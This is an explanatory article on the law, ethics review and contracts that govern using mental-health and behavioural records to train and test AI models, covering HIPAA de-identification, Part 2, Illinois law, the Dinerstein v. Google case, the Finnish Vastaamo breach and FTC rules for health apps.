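# Privacy law and data use agreements in AI research on mental-health and behavioural records

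## What are behavioural and mental-health records, and which rules reach them?

Behavioural and mental-health records contain information about a person's psychological life, such as a diagnosis in a hospital database, a psychiatrist's notes, the transcript of a therapy session, or the sleep and movement data on a phone. Artificial intelligence researchers use these records to train models, for instance to estimate from a patient's notes how likely that patient is to attempt suicide, and to test whether existing models, including the large language models behind chatbots, give sound answers about real patients. Most of the records were collected for a purpose other than research, usually treatment or billing, so using them for research is called *secondary use*.

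Law, research ethics and private contracts all restrict secondary use of these records. No single authority wrote the restrictions, and they are poorly coordinated. Whether a researcher may feed a record to a model depends on who holds the record, whether it still identifies anyone, what the patient agreed to, what the researcher signed, and whose computer the model runs on.

### The kinds of record

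The simplest of these records are coded hospital data, which are tables of diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and admission dates. In the coding system that American hospitals use, F32.2 stands for a single severe episode of major depression. MIMIC (the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a widely used research collection of coded hospital data, comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to Brown University's guide to the collection, *MIMIC-IV*, version 3.1 covers 546,028 hospital stays by 223,452 people between 2008 and 2022. General hospitals also treat people with depression, addiction and psychosis, so their diagnoses are in the same tables as other patients', even though MIMIC is not a psychiatric collection.

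Psychiatric notes describe in prose what the patient said, how the patient seemed, and what the clinician plans to do next. An invented but ordinary note might read, "Has not slept since the divorce. Says her brother is drinking again and hit their mother at Easter. Denies any plan to harm herself." Coded tables leave out most of this detail, so researchers want the notes as well.

A therapy transcript contains more detail because it keeps every word. Suppose a university counselling service records a session with a student who has panic attacks before exams, and software transcribes the recording. A researcher might use the transcript to train a model that rates how well the counsellor listened. The researcher would also receive the student's account of the panic attacks and of whatever else came up in the session.

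Passive sensing is the continuous collection of data such as location, sleep, calls and screen use by a phone or wearable, without a clinician or any action by the person. The GLOBEM dataset, for example, holds phone and wearable data from university students. Researchers call the wider practice of measuring people through their devices *digital phenotyping*, and they first applied it in psychiatry. *Digital Phenotyping in Health Research* (Badier et al., 2026) reviewed 162 studies of wearable devices across all fields of health. Half used activity trackers and about a fifth used smartphones, and the most common measurements were activity, sleep, steps and heart rate. The median study had 96 participants, though the largest had 419,093.

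Finally, people write about their own mental health. Someone might post on a public forum that they have stopped taking their lithium, or tell a chatbot and ask whether it is dangerous. Either message can reveal as much as a line in a psychiatrist's file, even though no psychiatrist has handled it.

### Why these records are sensitive

People can lose a job, a custody case or a friendship because of a recorded diagnosis of schizophrenia or addiction, even decades after the episode is over, whereas a record of a broken wrist rarely harms anyone. This is the familiar reason for keeping mental-health records secret, and it applies to every kind of record above.

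Free text also contains information about other people. The brother in the invented note was never a patient and never signed a form, yet the note contains an accusation of violence against him. If a hospital removes the patient's name, the brother is still described in the note, and a cousin who remembers that Easter could identify the whole family from one sentence.

In behavioural data, the sensitive fact may not appear until somebody computes it. *Sensing Apps and Public Data Sets for Digital Phenotyping of Mental Health* (Mendes et al., 2022) describes how this happens. A phone first gathers raw signals, such as GPS positions, keyboard inputs and voice. For passive collection, the owner only has to grant the app permission. Software then infers from these signals how much the owner slept, moved about and saw other people. A statistical or machine-learning model looks for patterns that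 go with a mood or a disorder, and a clinician can use the result. Of the 31 sensing apps in the review, 11 sorted people by mental state or disorder and 6 tried to predict one.

Mendes and colleagues judged the evidence for high-quality indicators of mental state to be limited. Sharing the data is still risky when inferences are weak, because an employer who acts on a wrong guess that an applicant has bipolar disorder does the applicant as much harm as one who guesses right.

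### The Vastaamo breach

The clearest example of how exposure affects patients comes from Finland, where an attacker stole records from Vastaamo, a private psychotherapy provider. According to the prosecutors' account in the district court's judgment, Länsi-Uudenmaan käräjäoikeus' *Tuomio R 23/3965* (2024), the attacker found Vastaamo's server by scanning the internet for servers with open ports and weak or missing passwords. In November 2018, they say, the attacker logged in to its database and downloaded the records of about 33,000 patients, including notes of their visits.

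Nearly two years later, the attacker demanded 40 bitcoins from Vastaamo, then worth 366,000 euros, and threatened to put the records online. Vastaamo did not pay. The attacker published 100 patients' records on 21 October 2020 and another 100 the next day, then started a script meant to release 100 a day until none were left. A faulty command in the script published all of them at once. On 24 October the attacker began demanding 200 or 500 euros in cryptocurrency from each patient. Prosecutors counted 20,745 attempted extortions of patients and 20 cases in which the patient paid. The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* gives a higher figure of more than 24,000 people who reported a demand. Many of the victims were children or people in treatment for severe trauma. Newsday reported that Jenni Raiskio, a lawyer for some 1,500 of the victims,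 told the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat that at least a few victims had died by suicide.

In April 2024 the district court convicted the attacker, Aleksanteri Kivimäki, who has always denied the crimes. The Helsinki Court of Appeal raised his sentence to six years and eleven months in February 2026. On 13 July 2026 the Supreme Court refused leave to appeal, which made the conviction final, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026). By then Kivimäki was free, because the appeal court had ended his detention while the case continued. Police issued a wanted notice, and his lawyer thought he was abroad.

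The Court of Appeal acquitted Vastaamo's former chief executive in December 2025. The company had left its database exposed to the internet from November 2017 to March 2019 and had not notified the data protection authority of the breach. A district court had convicted the executive for failing to encrypt or pseudonymise the records (to pseudonymise is to replace names with codes and keep the key elsewhere). *From GDPR Compliance Failure to Criminal Offence* (Hård af Segerstad, 2026) explains that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists encryption and pseudonymisation as examples of suitable security, and that the court held that omitting an example is not a crime. The acquittal was not yet final in January 2026. It does not affect the regulator's power to fine companies or the patients' right to claim damages.

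Those damages are modest. Finland's Insurance Court has set compensation for suffering at 1,000 to 2,000 euros per victim, depending on how sensitive the therapy data were (Piiroinen, 2026, *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon*).

The Vastaamo breach involved no researchers or AI models, and the files carried names and contact details, which research datasets normally lack. The breach is therefore good evidence of what exposure does to patients, but not of how often research data leak. It also explains why so much of the law depends on whether a record can still be traced to a person. *Re-identification* means linking a record stripped of identifiers to the person it describes.

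### From the hospital to the model

MIMIC is a clear example of the path these records usually take. A woman arrives at the Boston hospital after an overdose. Staff record her diagnosis, drugs and blood tests, and write notes about what happened. They collect this information to treat her, and the hospital stores it in archives that weren't designed for research.

The makers of MIMIC then copy the records and remove names and other identifiers. The result is *de-identified data*, which in the United States means data that meet one of two standards in HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996.

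The website PhysioNet distributes MIMIC free of charge but under *controlled access*, which means that only approved users who have identified themselves and accepted binding terms can get it. MIT, which built the collection with the hospital, tells applicants to complete a course in research on human subjects, obtain approval as a credentialed user and sign a *data use agreement*, a contract stating who may use a dataset, for what purpose and under what conditions. They can then work on the data in the cloud or download them.

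The researcher trains a model on most of the records and tests it on the rest. If the model works, the last step is to release it. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tell users to treat any model derived from the collection as if it contained sensitive information. Anyone who wants to share such a model should do so on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the original records. The agreement that covers the overdose patient's record therefore also limits what other people may do with the model, possibly years later.

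Some records, such as chatbot conversations, may never leave the company that collected them, because the same company can store them, train a model on them and release that model. In that case, no outsider has to apply for access to the records.

### Training, testing and sending

People speak loosely of "using" a record with AI, and the looseness hides three different acts.

In training, software runs the records through a model many times and adjusts the *model weights*, the numbers that determine what the model does, until its outputs come closer to the right answers. The weights usually retain general patterns from the records, such as which drugs go with which diagnoses. Sometimes they retain a detail of one particular record, which researchers call *memorisation*. Any copy of the weights contains whatever they have retained.

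Testing, or evaluation, does not change the model's weights. The researcher runs the model on records that were not used to train it, compares its answers with what happened to the patients, and publishes a score. Sending a record to a finished model and getting an answer back, which engineers call *inference*, does not change the weights either. A doctor does this when she pastes in a long note and asks for a summary. Testing and inference are the same computation, but their purposes differ. A summary for the doctor treating the patient is part of the patient's care, while an accuracy score for a journal is research and may need separate approval.

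Testing a *hosted model*, one that runs on another company's servers, can disclose records even if the researcher does no training. To test such a model on a thousand psychiatric notes, the researcher has to send the notes to the company. Depending on its terms, the company might delete them at once, keep them for a month, let its staff read some of them to check for misuse of the service, or train its next model on them. By contrast, a researcher who trains a model on a computer inside the hospital discloses nothing to outsiders, at least until somebody copies the weights out.

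Any proposed use of a record raises two questions, whether it changes a model and whether the record leaves the institution that holds it. If the record leaves, limits on disclosure apply even if the model doesn't change. Limits on release apply to any use that changes a model, including one where the record stays inside the institution.

### Four sources of constraint

Privacy statutes cover different records in different countries. In the United States, HIPAA's Privacy Rule covers health records that providers, insurers and their contractors hold, so it applies to a sentence about stopping lithium in a psychiatrist's file but not to the same sentence on a forum. European and British law give health data extra protection largely regardless of who holds them.

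Ethics review is separate from privacy law, though statutes often require it. An *ethics board*, called an institutional review board in the United States, is a committee that reviews research on people. It weighs a study's risks and considers whether participants consented or whether the researchers may proceed without consent. Students who agreed to wear a tracker for a sleep study did not clearly consent to the use of their data to build a commercial depression detector.

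Contract binds whoever signs it, and can be much stricter than statute. The data use agreement is the main example.

The terms of the company that hosts a model are the newest of the four, and researchers easily overlook them because nobody at the hospital or the university wrote them. They set how long the company keeps what users send and who may look at it. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) suggested, as one option, using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service if the researcher first filled in a form to opt out of human review. Without the form, Microsoft's reviewers might have read records that the researcher had promised not to show anyone.

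MIMIC also shows that an act can pass one of these tests and fail another. Because the records meet HIPAA's standard for de-identified data, the Privacy Rule does not stop a researcher from pasting them into ChatGPT, but the data use agreement does. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) states that the agreement prohibits giving third parties access to the data, including by sending it through an API (which lets one program pass data to another) or using it on online platforms. The notice adds that outside language-model services must not retain any MIMIC data, and strongly recommends running models locally.

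Columbia University's *Attestation Language*, a statement for staff who use AI in patient care, permits them to enter *protected health information* (identifiable health information covered by HIPAA) into AI tools on the university's approved list, which includes Columbia's own Enterprise GPT. A doctor there may therefore enter a named patient's record into an approved tool, while a researcher there may not enter a MIMIC record with the name removed into ChatGPT, which can seem backwards. Presumably this is because Columbia has examined the tools on its list, whereas PhysioNet cannot examine every service its users might choose.

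## When does US health-privacy law let clinical records be used to train a model?

Suppose a psychiatric clinic in Illinois wants to take a language model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, or train it a little further, on ten years of the clinic's electronic notes. The clinic hopes the model will draft notes in the clinic's style and flag patients who may be close to a suicide attempt.

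HIPAA's Privacy Rule has no provision on training models. The federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first issued the rule in 2000, so a clinic's lawyers have to fit a training project into categories meant for treatment, billing and medical studies. By default, the clinic may use identifiable notes for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which roughly means running the clinic. Almost any other use requires either the patient's written permission or an exception in the rule.

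### Whom the rule binds

HHS guidance on de-identification lists three kinds of *covered entity*: health plans, clearinghouses (companies that convert billing data between formats), and healthcare providers that conduct certain standard transactions electronically, such as sending claims to insurers. A therapist who takes only cash may therefore fall outside HIPAA, however sensitive the files. The Illinois clinic bills insurers online, so HIPAA covers it.

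The rule also binds *business associates*, which are outside people or companies that handle protected health information on a covered entity's behalf. Examples include a billing firm and a company that hosts a model and receives identifiable notes from the clinic to run through it. A university researcher who receives notes for her own study is not a business associate, because she isn't doing the clinic's work. HIPAA generally stops applying to the notes once she has them, unless her employer is a covered entity. Their protection then depends on any agreement she signed and any other law that applies to her.

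### Asking the patients

The clinic could ask each patient for an *authorisation*, a signed form that permits a particular use. The form must describe the records, identify who will release and receive them, state the purpose, and give an expiry date or event (for research, this can be "none"). It must also state that patients can withdraw, whether their treatment depends on signing, and that a recipient might pass the records on without HIPAA's protection. Since 2013, HHS has accepted forms that cover future research if they describe it well enough for patients to expect the use. It is debatable whether a patient who agreed in 2016 to "research to improve care" should have expected their records to train a language model.

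This route is hard with ten years of notes, because some patients have moved, some have died, and others want nothing more to do with the clinic. The patients who reply will probably differ from those who don't, which is a serious problem for a model meant to recognise people in crisis.

Authorisation also protects patients less than it seems to. A patient can withdraw it, but the clinic does not have to undo what it has already done in reliance on it. A patient who withdraws the day after a model is trained has no clear right under HIPAA to make the clinic retrain it.

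### Asking a board instead

Under section 164.512(i), an ethics board or a *privacy board* (a committee that considers only the privacy question) can waive authorisation for research. The board must find that the use poses no more than minimal risk to privacy. This requires adequate plans to protect identifiers and to destroy them at the earliest opportunity, unless there is a good reason to keep them, as well as written assurances against improper reuse or disclosure. The board must also find that the researchers could not practicably do the work if they lacked either the waiver or the identifiable records.

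The clinic has a decent case because tracing thousands of former patients may well be impracticable and it can keep the notes on its own machines. It must still use only the minimum necessary information. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the current online federal code (eCFR), allows it to use an entire medical record only with a specific justification. Arguing that more data makes a better model is unlikely to be specific enough. A separate exception lets researchers look through records to prepare a study, for example to count how many notes mention a suicide attempt, as long as they take no protected information away.

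A waiver lets the clinic use notes that still contain names without notifying patients, although patients can ask for an account of certain disclosures to outsiders. The requirement to destroy identifiers is also hard to apply to machine learning. The clinic can delete its training files on schedule, but if the model has memorised a patient's name, the name remains in the weights. HHS wrote the criteria for spreadsheets and paper files, and they don't settle whether such a model counts as a retained identifier.

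The waiver also covers only research, which HIPAA defines as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. If the clinic wants only a better note-drafting tool and plans no study, a board cannot grant the waiver. If it does plan a study, the separate federal rule on research consent may also apply.

### Sharing a limited data set

A university team has offered to do the training for the clinic as a joint study. The clinic could send the team a *limited data set*, from which it has removed 16 kinds of direct identifier belonging to patients and to their relatives, employers and household members. These include names, street addresses, phone numbers and medical record numbers. The clinic may leave in towns, full ZIP codes, birth dates and dates of treatment. The dates matter for modelling how an illness develops.

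HIPAA requires a data use agreement for this, but not board approval. Under the eCFR, the agreement must at least set out the permitted uses and who may receive the data. The recipient must promise to use suitable safeguards, report any use outside the agreement, hold its agents to the same terms, and not identify or contact the patients. The purpose must be research, public health or health care operations.

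Enforcement is weak. A limited data set is still protected health information, but a recipient outside HIPAA, such as a start-up, is bound mainly by its data use agreement with the clinic. If the clinic knows of a pattern of serious violations, it must try to stop them and, if that fails, stop sharing data and report the problem to HHS. A clinic that does nothing violates HIPAA itself. But this duty depends on the clinic knowing about the violations, and it may never find out if it doesn't check what the start-up is doing.

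### Safe Harbor

Once data meet HIPAA's standard for de-identification, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts their use, so the clinic could train a model on them, publish them or sell them. The rule provides two ways to meet the standard, in a section that HHS last amended in 2013.

*Safe Harbor* is a checklist. The clinic must remove 18 kinds of identifier of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

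- names
- every place smaller than a state, except that the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if the area sharing them has more than 20,000 people (otherwise they become 000)
- every part of a date except the year, for dates directly related to the person, along with ages over 89 and anything that reveals them, although a single category of "90 or older" may stay
- phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
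- the numbers of medical records, accounts, health-plan beneficiaries, certificates and licences, and Social Security numbers
- serial numbers and other identifiers of devices and of vehicles, including number plates
- web addresses and IP addresses
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints
- full-face photographs and comparable images
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

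The clinic may give each record a code so that it can trace the patient later, as long as the code isn't derived from information about the patient and the clinic doesn't disclose the tracing method.

Under Safe Harbor, a hospital must also have no *actual knowledge* that someone could use the remaining information, alone or with other information, to identify a patient. HHS reads this narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge. A hospital fails the test if it leaves "former president of the State University" in a record, or if it has heard that the recipient owns a tool for identifying the patients. It does not fail just because it has read studies showing that researchers can re-identify such data. HHS wanted Safe Harbor to be simple and doesn't expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has those skills.

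This generous reading matters most for prose. HHS treats a name in a sentence the same as a name in a database column, so the clinic has to find and remove both. The invented note about the brother who is drinking again and hit his mother at Easter contains no names. The clinic probably has to remove "Easter", since it is more specific than a year. It can keep the brother, the drinking and the blow unless it actually knows that they would identify the family, and nobody at the clinic is likely to know that about one note among a hundred thousand. Researchers have tested how much this matters in practice by running experiments on notes with the names removed.

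### Expert Determination

The alternative is *Expert Determination*. A person with suitable knowledge and experience of accepted statistical and scientific de-identification methods applies them to the data. The expert must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and the results that justify the conclusion.

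HHS sets no number for a "very small" risk and doesn't require the expert to hold a particular degree. If it investigates, it will look at the expert's training and experience. Its guidance suggests considering how stable a detail is, how many people it singles out, and whether an outsider could find it linked to a name. By one estimate in the guidance, year of birth, sex and a three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents, while a full birth date, sex and a five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. An expert can lower the risk by deleting details, replacing an exact age with a range, or changing values slightly.

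An expert may let the clinic keep information that Safe Harbor would require it to remove, such as the month of a visit. But the expert's judgment depends on who will receive the data. An expert might find the risk very small if the notes go to six university researchers on a locked-down computer, and much larger if they go to a company that already has the location histories of millions of people. If the clinic later wants to publish the model for anyone to download, and the model has memorised parts of the notes, then anyone could be a recipient, and it isn't clear that the original determination covers that.

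HHS doesn't require an expert's determination to expire, though some experts set a time limit because computers improve and more data about people become available. HHS accepts that both de-identification methods leave some risk of identification, and it doesn't require a data use agreement for either. A recipient who isn't bound by HIPAA and has agreed to no restrictions can therefore try to re-identify the patients without breaking the Privacy Rule.

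### Calling it health care operations

The clinic's most convenient argument is that training a model is part of its own health care operations, for which HIPAA lets it use identifiable notes without the patient's signature or a board's approval. The definition of health care operations, in section 164.501, includes quality assessment and improvement, as long as generalisable knowledge is not the primary purpose of any resulting study. It also includes business management and the creation of de-identified data, but does not mention training a model.

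The argument is reasonable if the clinic trains a model on its own notes, runs it on its own computers and uses it only to improve its own patients' care. Hospitals have long used patient records to find wards with too many falls, and a model that flags suicide risk in the same hospital serves a similar purpose.

The argument that training counts as part of the clinic's own operations weakens as other people begin to benefit. A model that the clinic licenses to forty other clinics looks like a product, and a paper about the model looks like research. When an outside vendor wants the notes to improve software that it sells to everyone, it is hard to see the clinic's operations as the purpose. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *AI Contracts In Health Care* (2025) advises AI companies that training or product improvement needs "a strong case" that it counts as the covered entity's operations, and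 otherwise needs the patients' authorisation. The firm's caution carries some weight because it writes for companies that would like training to count as operations.

Patients may ask the clinic not to use their notes this way, but the clinic can usually refuse. Because quality improvement and research often involve the same computation, which rules apply can depend on what the clinic intended when it began the project.

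### Contractors and hosted models

The clinic probably doesn't own the computers needed to fine-tune a large model, so it may want to use a hosted one. If it sends identifiable notes to the host, the host becomes its business associate, and the two need a *business associate agreement* before any notes are sent. Pasting the notes into a consumer chatbot without that agreement is a violation, even if nobody at the chatbot company reads them.

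The agreement lets the host process the notes on the clinic's behalf, for example by summarising them or fine-tuning a private model for the clinic. Under the provision reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, a business associate may use the information only as its contract or the law allows and, with limited exceptions, may not do anything the clinic itself could not do. The agreement is therefore not a separate legal basis for training. If the clinic's project is research, it still needs an authorisation, a waiver or a limited data set, as well as the agreement with the host.

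The host therefore can't simply add the clinic's notes to the training data for its next general model. One exception lets the contract permit uses for the host's own "proper management and administration", and the host might argue that this includes improving its product. That argument is weak when the product is a model for other customers.

De-identification gives the host a much better route to training on the records. HHS says that a business associate may de-identify records only to the extent that its agreement authorises it. If the agreement allows this and lets the host keep the de-identified records for its own purposes, the host can use them to train any model it likes. A single clause that patients never see can therefore determine whether ten years of psychiatric notes are used in a commercial product.

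The documents may also conflict. Foley & Lardner describes commercial contracts that permit de-identification alongside business associate agreements that forbid it. The business associate agreement usually prevails. When the relationship ends, the host must return or destroy the protected information if feasible. Vendors sometimes claim that a model is no longer tied to the data after training. Foley & Lardner warns that courts and regulators may disagree if the model still reflects sensitive patient information, and recommends that the contract specify who keeps the model.

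### Psychotherapy notes and recorded sessions

HIPAA gives extra protection to one kind of mental-health record, *psychotherapy notes*. Under section 164.508(a)(2), the clinic needs the patient's authorisation for almost any use or disclosure of these notes. The therapist who wrote them may use them for treatment, and there are exceptions for matters such as defending a lawsuit that the patient brings. The exception for the clinic's own training programmes covers students and practitioners learning to counsel people, not the training of models.

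The exceptions to the authorisation requirement for psychotherapy notes do not include a waiver from an ethics board or the use of a limited data set. Even de-identifying the notes may require authorisation, because de-identification is itself a use of them.

However, most of what people would call therapy notes fall outside the definition. It covers notes in which a mental-health professional documents or analyses what was said in a counselling session, and only if the professional keeps them separate from the rest of the medical record. It excludes prescriptions, session times, the type and frequency of treatment, test results, and any summary of diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan, prognosis or progress. For example, a therapist's private notes analysing what a patient said about his father qualify, but the clinic may treat a progress note about the father in the main file like any other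 medical note. Probably only a small part of the clinic's ten years of notes has the extra protection.

AI tools that record sessions don't fit this definition well. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, announced in 2024 that it was introducing Abridge, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts the clinician's notes. According to CapRadio's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), the tool records entire appointments, including therapy sessions. Therapists must get the patient's consent before using it, but several said that the consent process doesn't explain where Kaiser stores the recordings, how long it keeps them, or who can access them, and that Kaiser hadn't told therapists either.

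Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker at Kaiser in Oakland, chose not to use the tool with her patients. Her union bargaining committee put such questions to management, and she summed up the answer as "We are compliant. That's it." She said managers often recommend Abridge to therapists who have fallen behind on their paperwork. These accounts, from one side of a workplace dispute, are good evidence of what the therapists know but weaker evidence of what Kaiser does with the recordings.

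The note that such a tool drafts goes into the ordinary medical record, so it is not a psychotherapy note. A lawyer could argue either side about the recording. It captures the conversation more fully than written notes, and a company might well store it apart from the patient's file, but a machine made it, and the definition covers notes recorded by a mental-health professional. If the recording is not a psychotherapy note, HIPAA gives a word-for-word account of a therapy session less protection than the therapist's psychotherapy notes about it. What the vendor may do with the recording then depends mainly on its business associate agreement, including any clause on de-identification. A patient would need to see this agreement, but a therapist asking for consent often can't describe it.

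### Substance-use records

Some of the clinic's notes may fall under a second set of federal rules, known as *Part 2* after its place in the Code of Federal Regulations. Congress wanted people to be able to seek treatment for addiction without fear that the record would be used against them. eCFR's *Confidentiality of Substance Use Disorder Patient Records* aims to ensure that the record does not leave a patient "more vulnerable" than someone with the same disorder who never sought help.

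Part 2 covers records that identify a patient of a federally assisted programme as having a substance-use disorder. Federal assistance is defined very broadly, and taking part in Medicare or having tax-exempt status is enough. The definition of "programme" is narrower. In a general hospital, it covers only a unit that presents itself as treating addiction, or staff whose main job is treating it. If the Illinois clinic runs an addiction service, that service's notes are Part 2 records, but a note in which a psychiatrist outside the service mentions a patient's drinking may not be. The clinic will have to separate the two kinds of note before it trains a model, which takes work because the notes are written in prose.

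HHS amended Part 2 in February 2024, and organisations have had to comply fully since 16 February 2026. A patient can now sign one consent for all future treatment, payment and health care operations. A hospital or insurer that receives records under that consent can generally pass them on under HIPAA's rules, though not for use in legal proceedings against the patient. HHS also extended HIPAA's civil and criminal penalties to Part 2 and created a category of substance-use counselling notes, defined much like psychotherapy notes.

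For research, a programme's director may release identifiable records without the patient's consent after determining that the recipient meets one of several standards. A recipient covered by HIPAA needs patients' authorisation or a waiver, so in practice a waiver can give access to these records too. A recipient under the federal rules on human research must show that it complies with them or is exempt. A programme covered by HIPAA can also rely on HIPAA's research provisions.

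The conditions on the researcher are stricter than under HIPAA alone, and they continue to apply after the data are shared. According to the eCFR, researchers must resist attempts to obtain the records, in court if necessary. They may pass identifiable information only back to the organisation that supplied it, apart from a tightly controlled exception for linking datasets. They may include the data in published reports only in aggregate, de-identified to HIPAA's standard.

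A researcher who holds such records would therefore have trouble sending them to a hosted model, since that passes them to somebody else. The programme has more options, because it can hire a *qualified service organisation*, a contractor that agrees in writing to be fully bound by Part 2, for jobs such as data processing. Part 2 regulates "research reports" and identifiable information, and a trained model's weights are not obviously either. The cautious course is to de-identify the notes before training, because Part 2's restrictions apply only to records that would identify a patient.

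### A stricter state law

HIPAA overrides conflicting state laws unless they protect patients' privacy better, so the Illinois clinic must also comply with the state's Mental Health and Developmental Disabilities Confidentiality Act. That Act covers mental-health records and communications generally, including the progress notes that HIPAA treats as ordinary health records.

A valid consent under the Act must specify who will receive the information, the purpose, the kind of information and when the consent expires. Blanket consent to the disclosure of unspecified information is invalid. An ethics board's waiver under HIPAA doesn't remove these requirements. To send identifiable notes to the university team, the clinic needs consent in the form the state requires or an exception in the state's statute. The Act also lets people sue over violations, which HIPAA does not.

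### Payment and *Dinerstein v. Google*

Under HIPAA, a covered entity such as the clinic *sells* protected health information when it discloses the information and directly or indirectly receives remuneration for it from the recipient. A sale requires an authorisation from each patient that mentions the payment. Research disclosures are exempt from this requirement if the payment covers no more than the reasonable cost of preparing and sending the data. These rules don't apply to de-identified data, which the clinic may sell at any price.

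The best-known American lawsuit about records and machine learning raised the question of whether a model can count as payment for records. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2020) sets out the facts, taking the patient's allegations as true because the case never reached a trial. Under an agreement of December 2016, the University of Chicago gave Google the records of every adult who had used its hospital between January 2010 and June 2016. Google trained models on them to predict patients' future medical events. The records the partners called "de-identified" included dates of service and free-text notes. The University of California, San Francisco, which supplied records for the same study, had left both out.

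The records could not meet Safe Harbor because they included dates. In their agreement, the university and Google called them a limited data set, which may include dates but is still protected health information. Google promised not to identify anyone. The university received a perpetual licence to use the "Trained Models and Predictions" for its own non-commercial research.

Matt Dinerstein had stayed at the hospital twice in June 2015, carrying a phone with Google apps on it. He argued that Google could identify patients by matching the dates in the records with its own location data, but he did not allege that it had done so. On admission, he had signed a form agreeing that the hospital could share his medical information for low-risk research approved by its ethics board, and that he would receive no share of any profits. In return, the hospital had promised to follow federal and state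 law and, in its privacy notice, to get written permission before selling his information.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (2020) found no sign that the university had broken the rules on limited data sets or board waivers. On the question of a sale, however, Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer wrote that the licence "appears to qualify as direct or indirect remuneration" and that it was plainly not a fee for the cost of preparing data. She rejected the university's argument that a sale requires payment in money, because HIPAA's definition is broader. Dinerstein had therefore plausibly alleged that the university broke its promise to obey federal law.

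The patient still lost his case. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so he had sued for breach of contract, which in Illinois requires damages. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Update From LitLand* (2020), the court rejected both of his arguments for damages, that he had overpaid for his care and that Google owed him a royalty.

On 11 July 2023 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. Federal courts can hear a claim only from someone who has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury. The judges found that Dinerstein did not meet this requirement, according to Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023). They considered the risk that Google would one day identify him hypothetical, and held that a broken promise without actual harm was not enough.

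The appeals court changed the judgment to a dismissal for lack of standing, which means it had no power to decide whether the university had done anything wrong. It didn't decide whether a licence to a trained model is payment for records, or whether the hospital's privacy notice was a contract. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises healthcare companies, therefore reads too much into the ruling when it concludes that a data holder is liable only if there is "some bad intent or actual bad act". Pallmeyer's view of the licence was a ruling on allegations, and no other court has to follow it. HHS can still take up the question, and state courts aren't bound by the federal test for injury. Duffourc and Gerke (2024), in *Health Care AI and Patient Privacy*, treat the case as a sign of the legal trouble hospitals may face when they work with for-profit companies, even if the data don't explicitly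 identify patients.

Dinerstein also sued under general Illinois law, not the state's mental-health Act. The psychiatric clinic could face a stronger claim because its patients could sue under that Act, which was written for records like theirs. The Act also forbids blanket consent, and a form like the one Dinerstein signed, which covered medical information "in any form", looks a lot like blanket consent.

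If a company offers to fine-tune the clinic's model for free in exchange for a limited data set of its notes, the clinic would be wise to assume that the free model counts as payment under HIPAA's rule on sales. The clinic could instead pay the company to do the work as a business associate that may not keep the notes. Or it could have an expert certify the notes as de-identified before sharing them. The sales rule would then not apply, but patients would be left with whatever protection the clinic writes into the contract.

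## What protects data from apps, wearables and chatbots in the United States?

Whether HIPAA protects what someone types into a health app can depend on how they got the app. For example, a woman in Seattle with bipolar disorder might rate her mood on her phone every evening, and one night enter 2 out of 10 with the note "Third night without sleep. Stopped the lithium." If her psychiatrist's clinic gave her the app, the entry is protected health information and the app's developer is the clinic's business associate, so HIPAA applies to both. If she found the app in an app store, HIPAA doesn't apply to an identical entry.

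HIPAA binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it does not bind most makers of mood trackers, smart watches and general chatbots. Sherman (2026) points out in *The US AI health data collision* that federal law limits how hospitals and insurers may use personal data to train AI, while many other companies have far more freedom with the same data.

If the woman asks her clinic to send her file to an app she chose, HIPAA stops protecting the copy once the app receives it, according to HHS guidance. The clinic generally can't refuse, even if it knows the app will share the file for research or store it unencrypted.

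Companies outside HIPAA will soon find it easier to collect patients' records, so more records will probably reach them. In November 2026 HHS published changes to the Privacy Rule that give clinics 15 days, instead of 30, to answer a patient's request for records. The changes also make transfers to personal health apps free (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). They take effect on 19 January 2027, and the deadline for compliance is 19 July 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*).

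### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal regulator for data that HIPAA doesn't cover. It enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices, such as whether an app keeps their mood entries private. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition.

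Neither test requires a company to ask users before it trains a model on their mood entries. A company that says clearly what it will do may not be deceiving anyone, and the FTC would then have to show a substantial injury. The Act also does not cover most non-profit organisations, including most universities.

The second tool, the FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), is narrower. It covers "personal health records", which are electronic records of identifiable health information that the person controls and that can draw on multiple sources. The rule dates from 2009. Amendments in force since 29 July 2024 clarify that it covers many health apps, and that a breach includes a company's own unauthorised disclosure as well as a hacker's intrusion. After a breach, the company must notify its users and the FTC, and sometimes the media.

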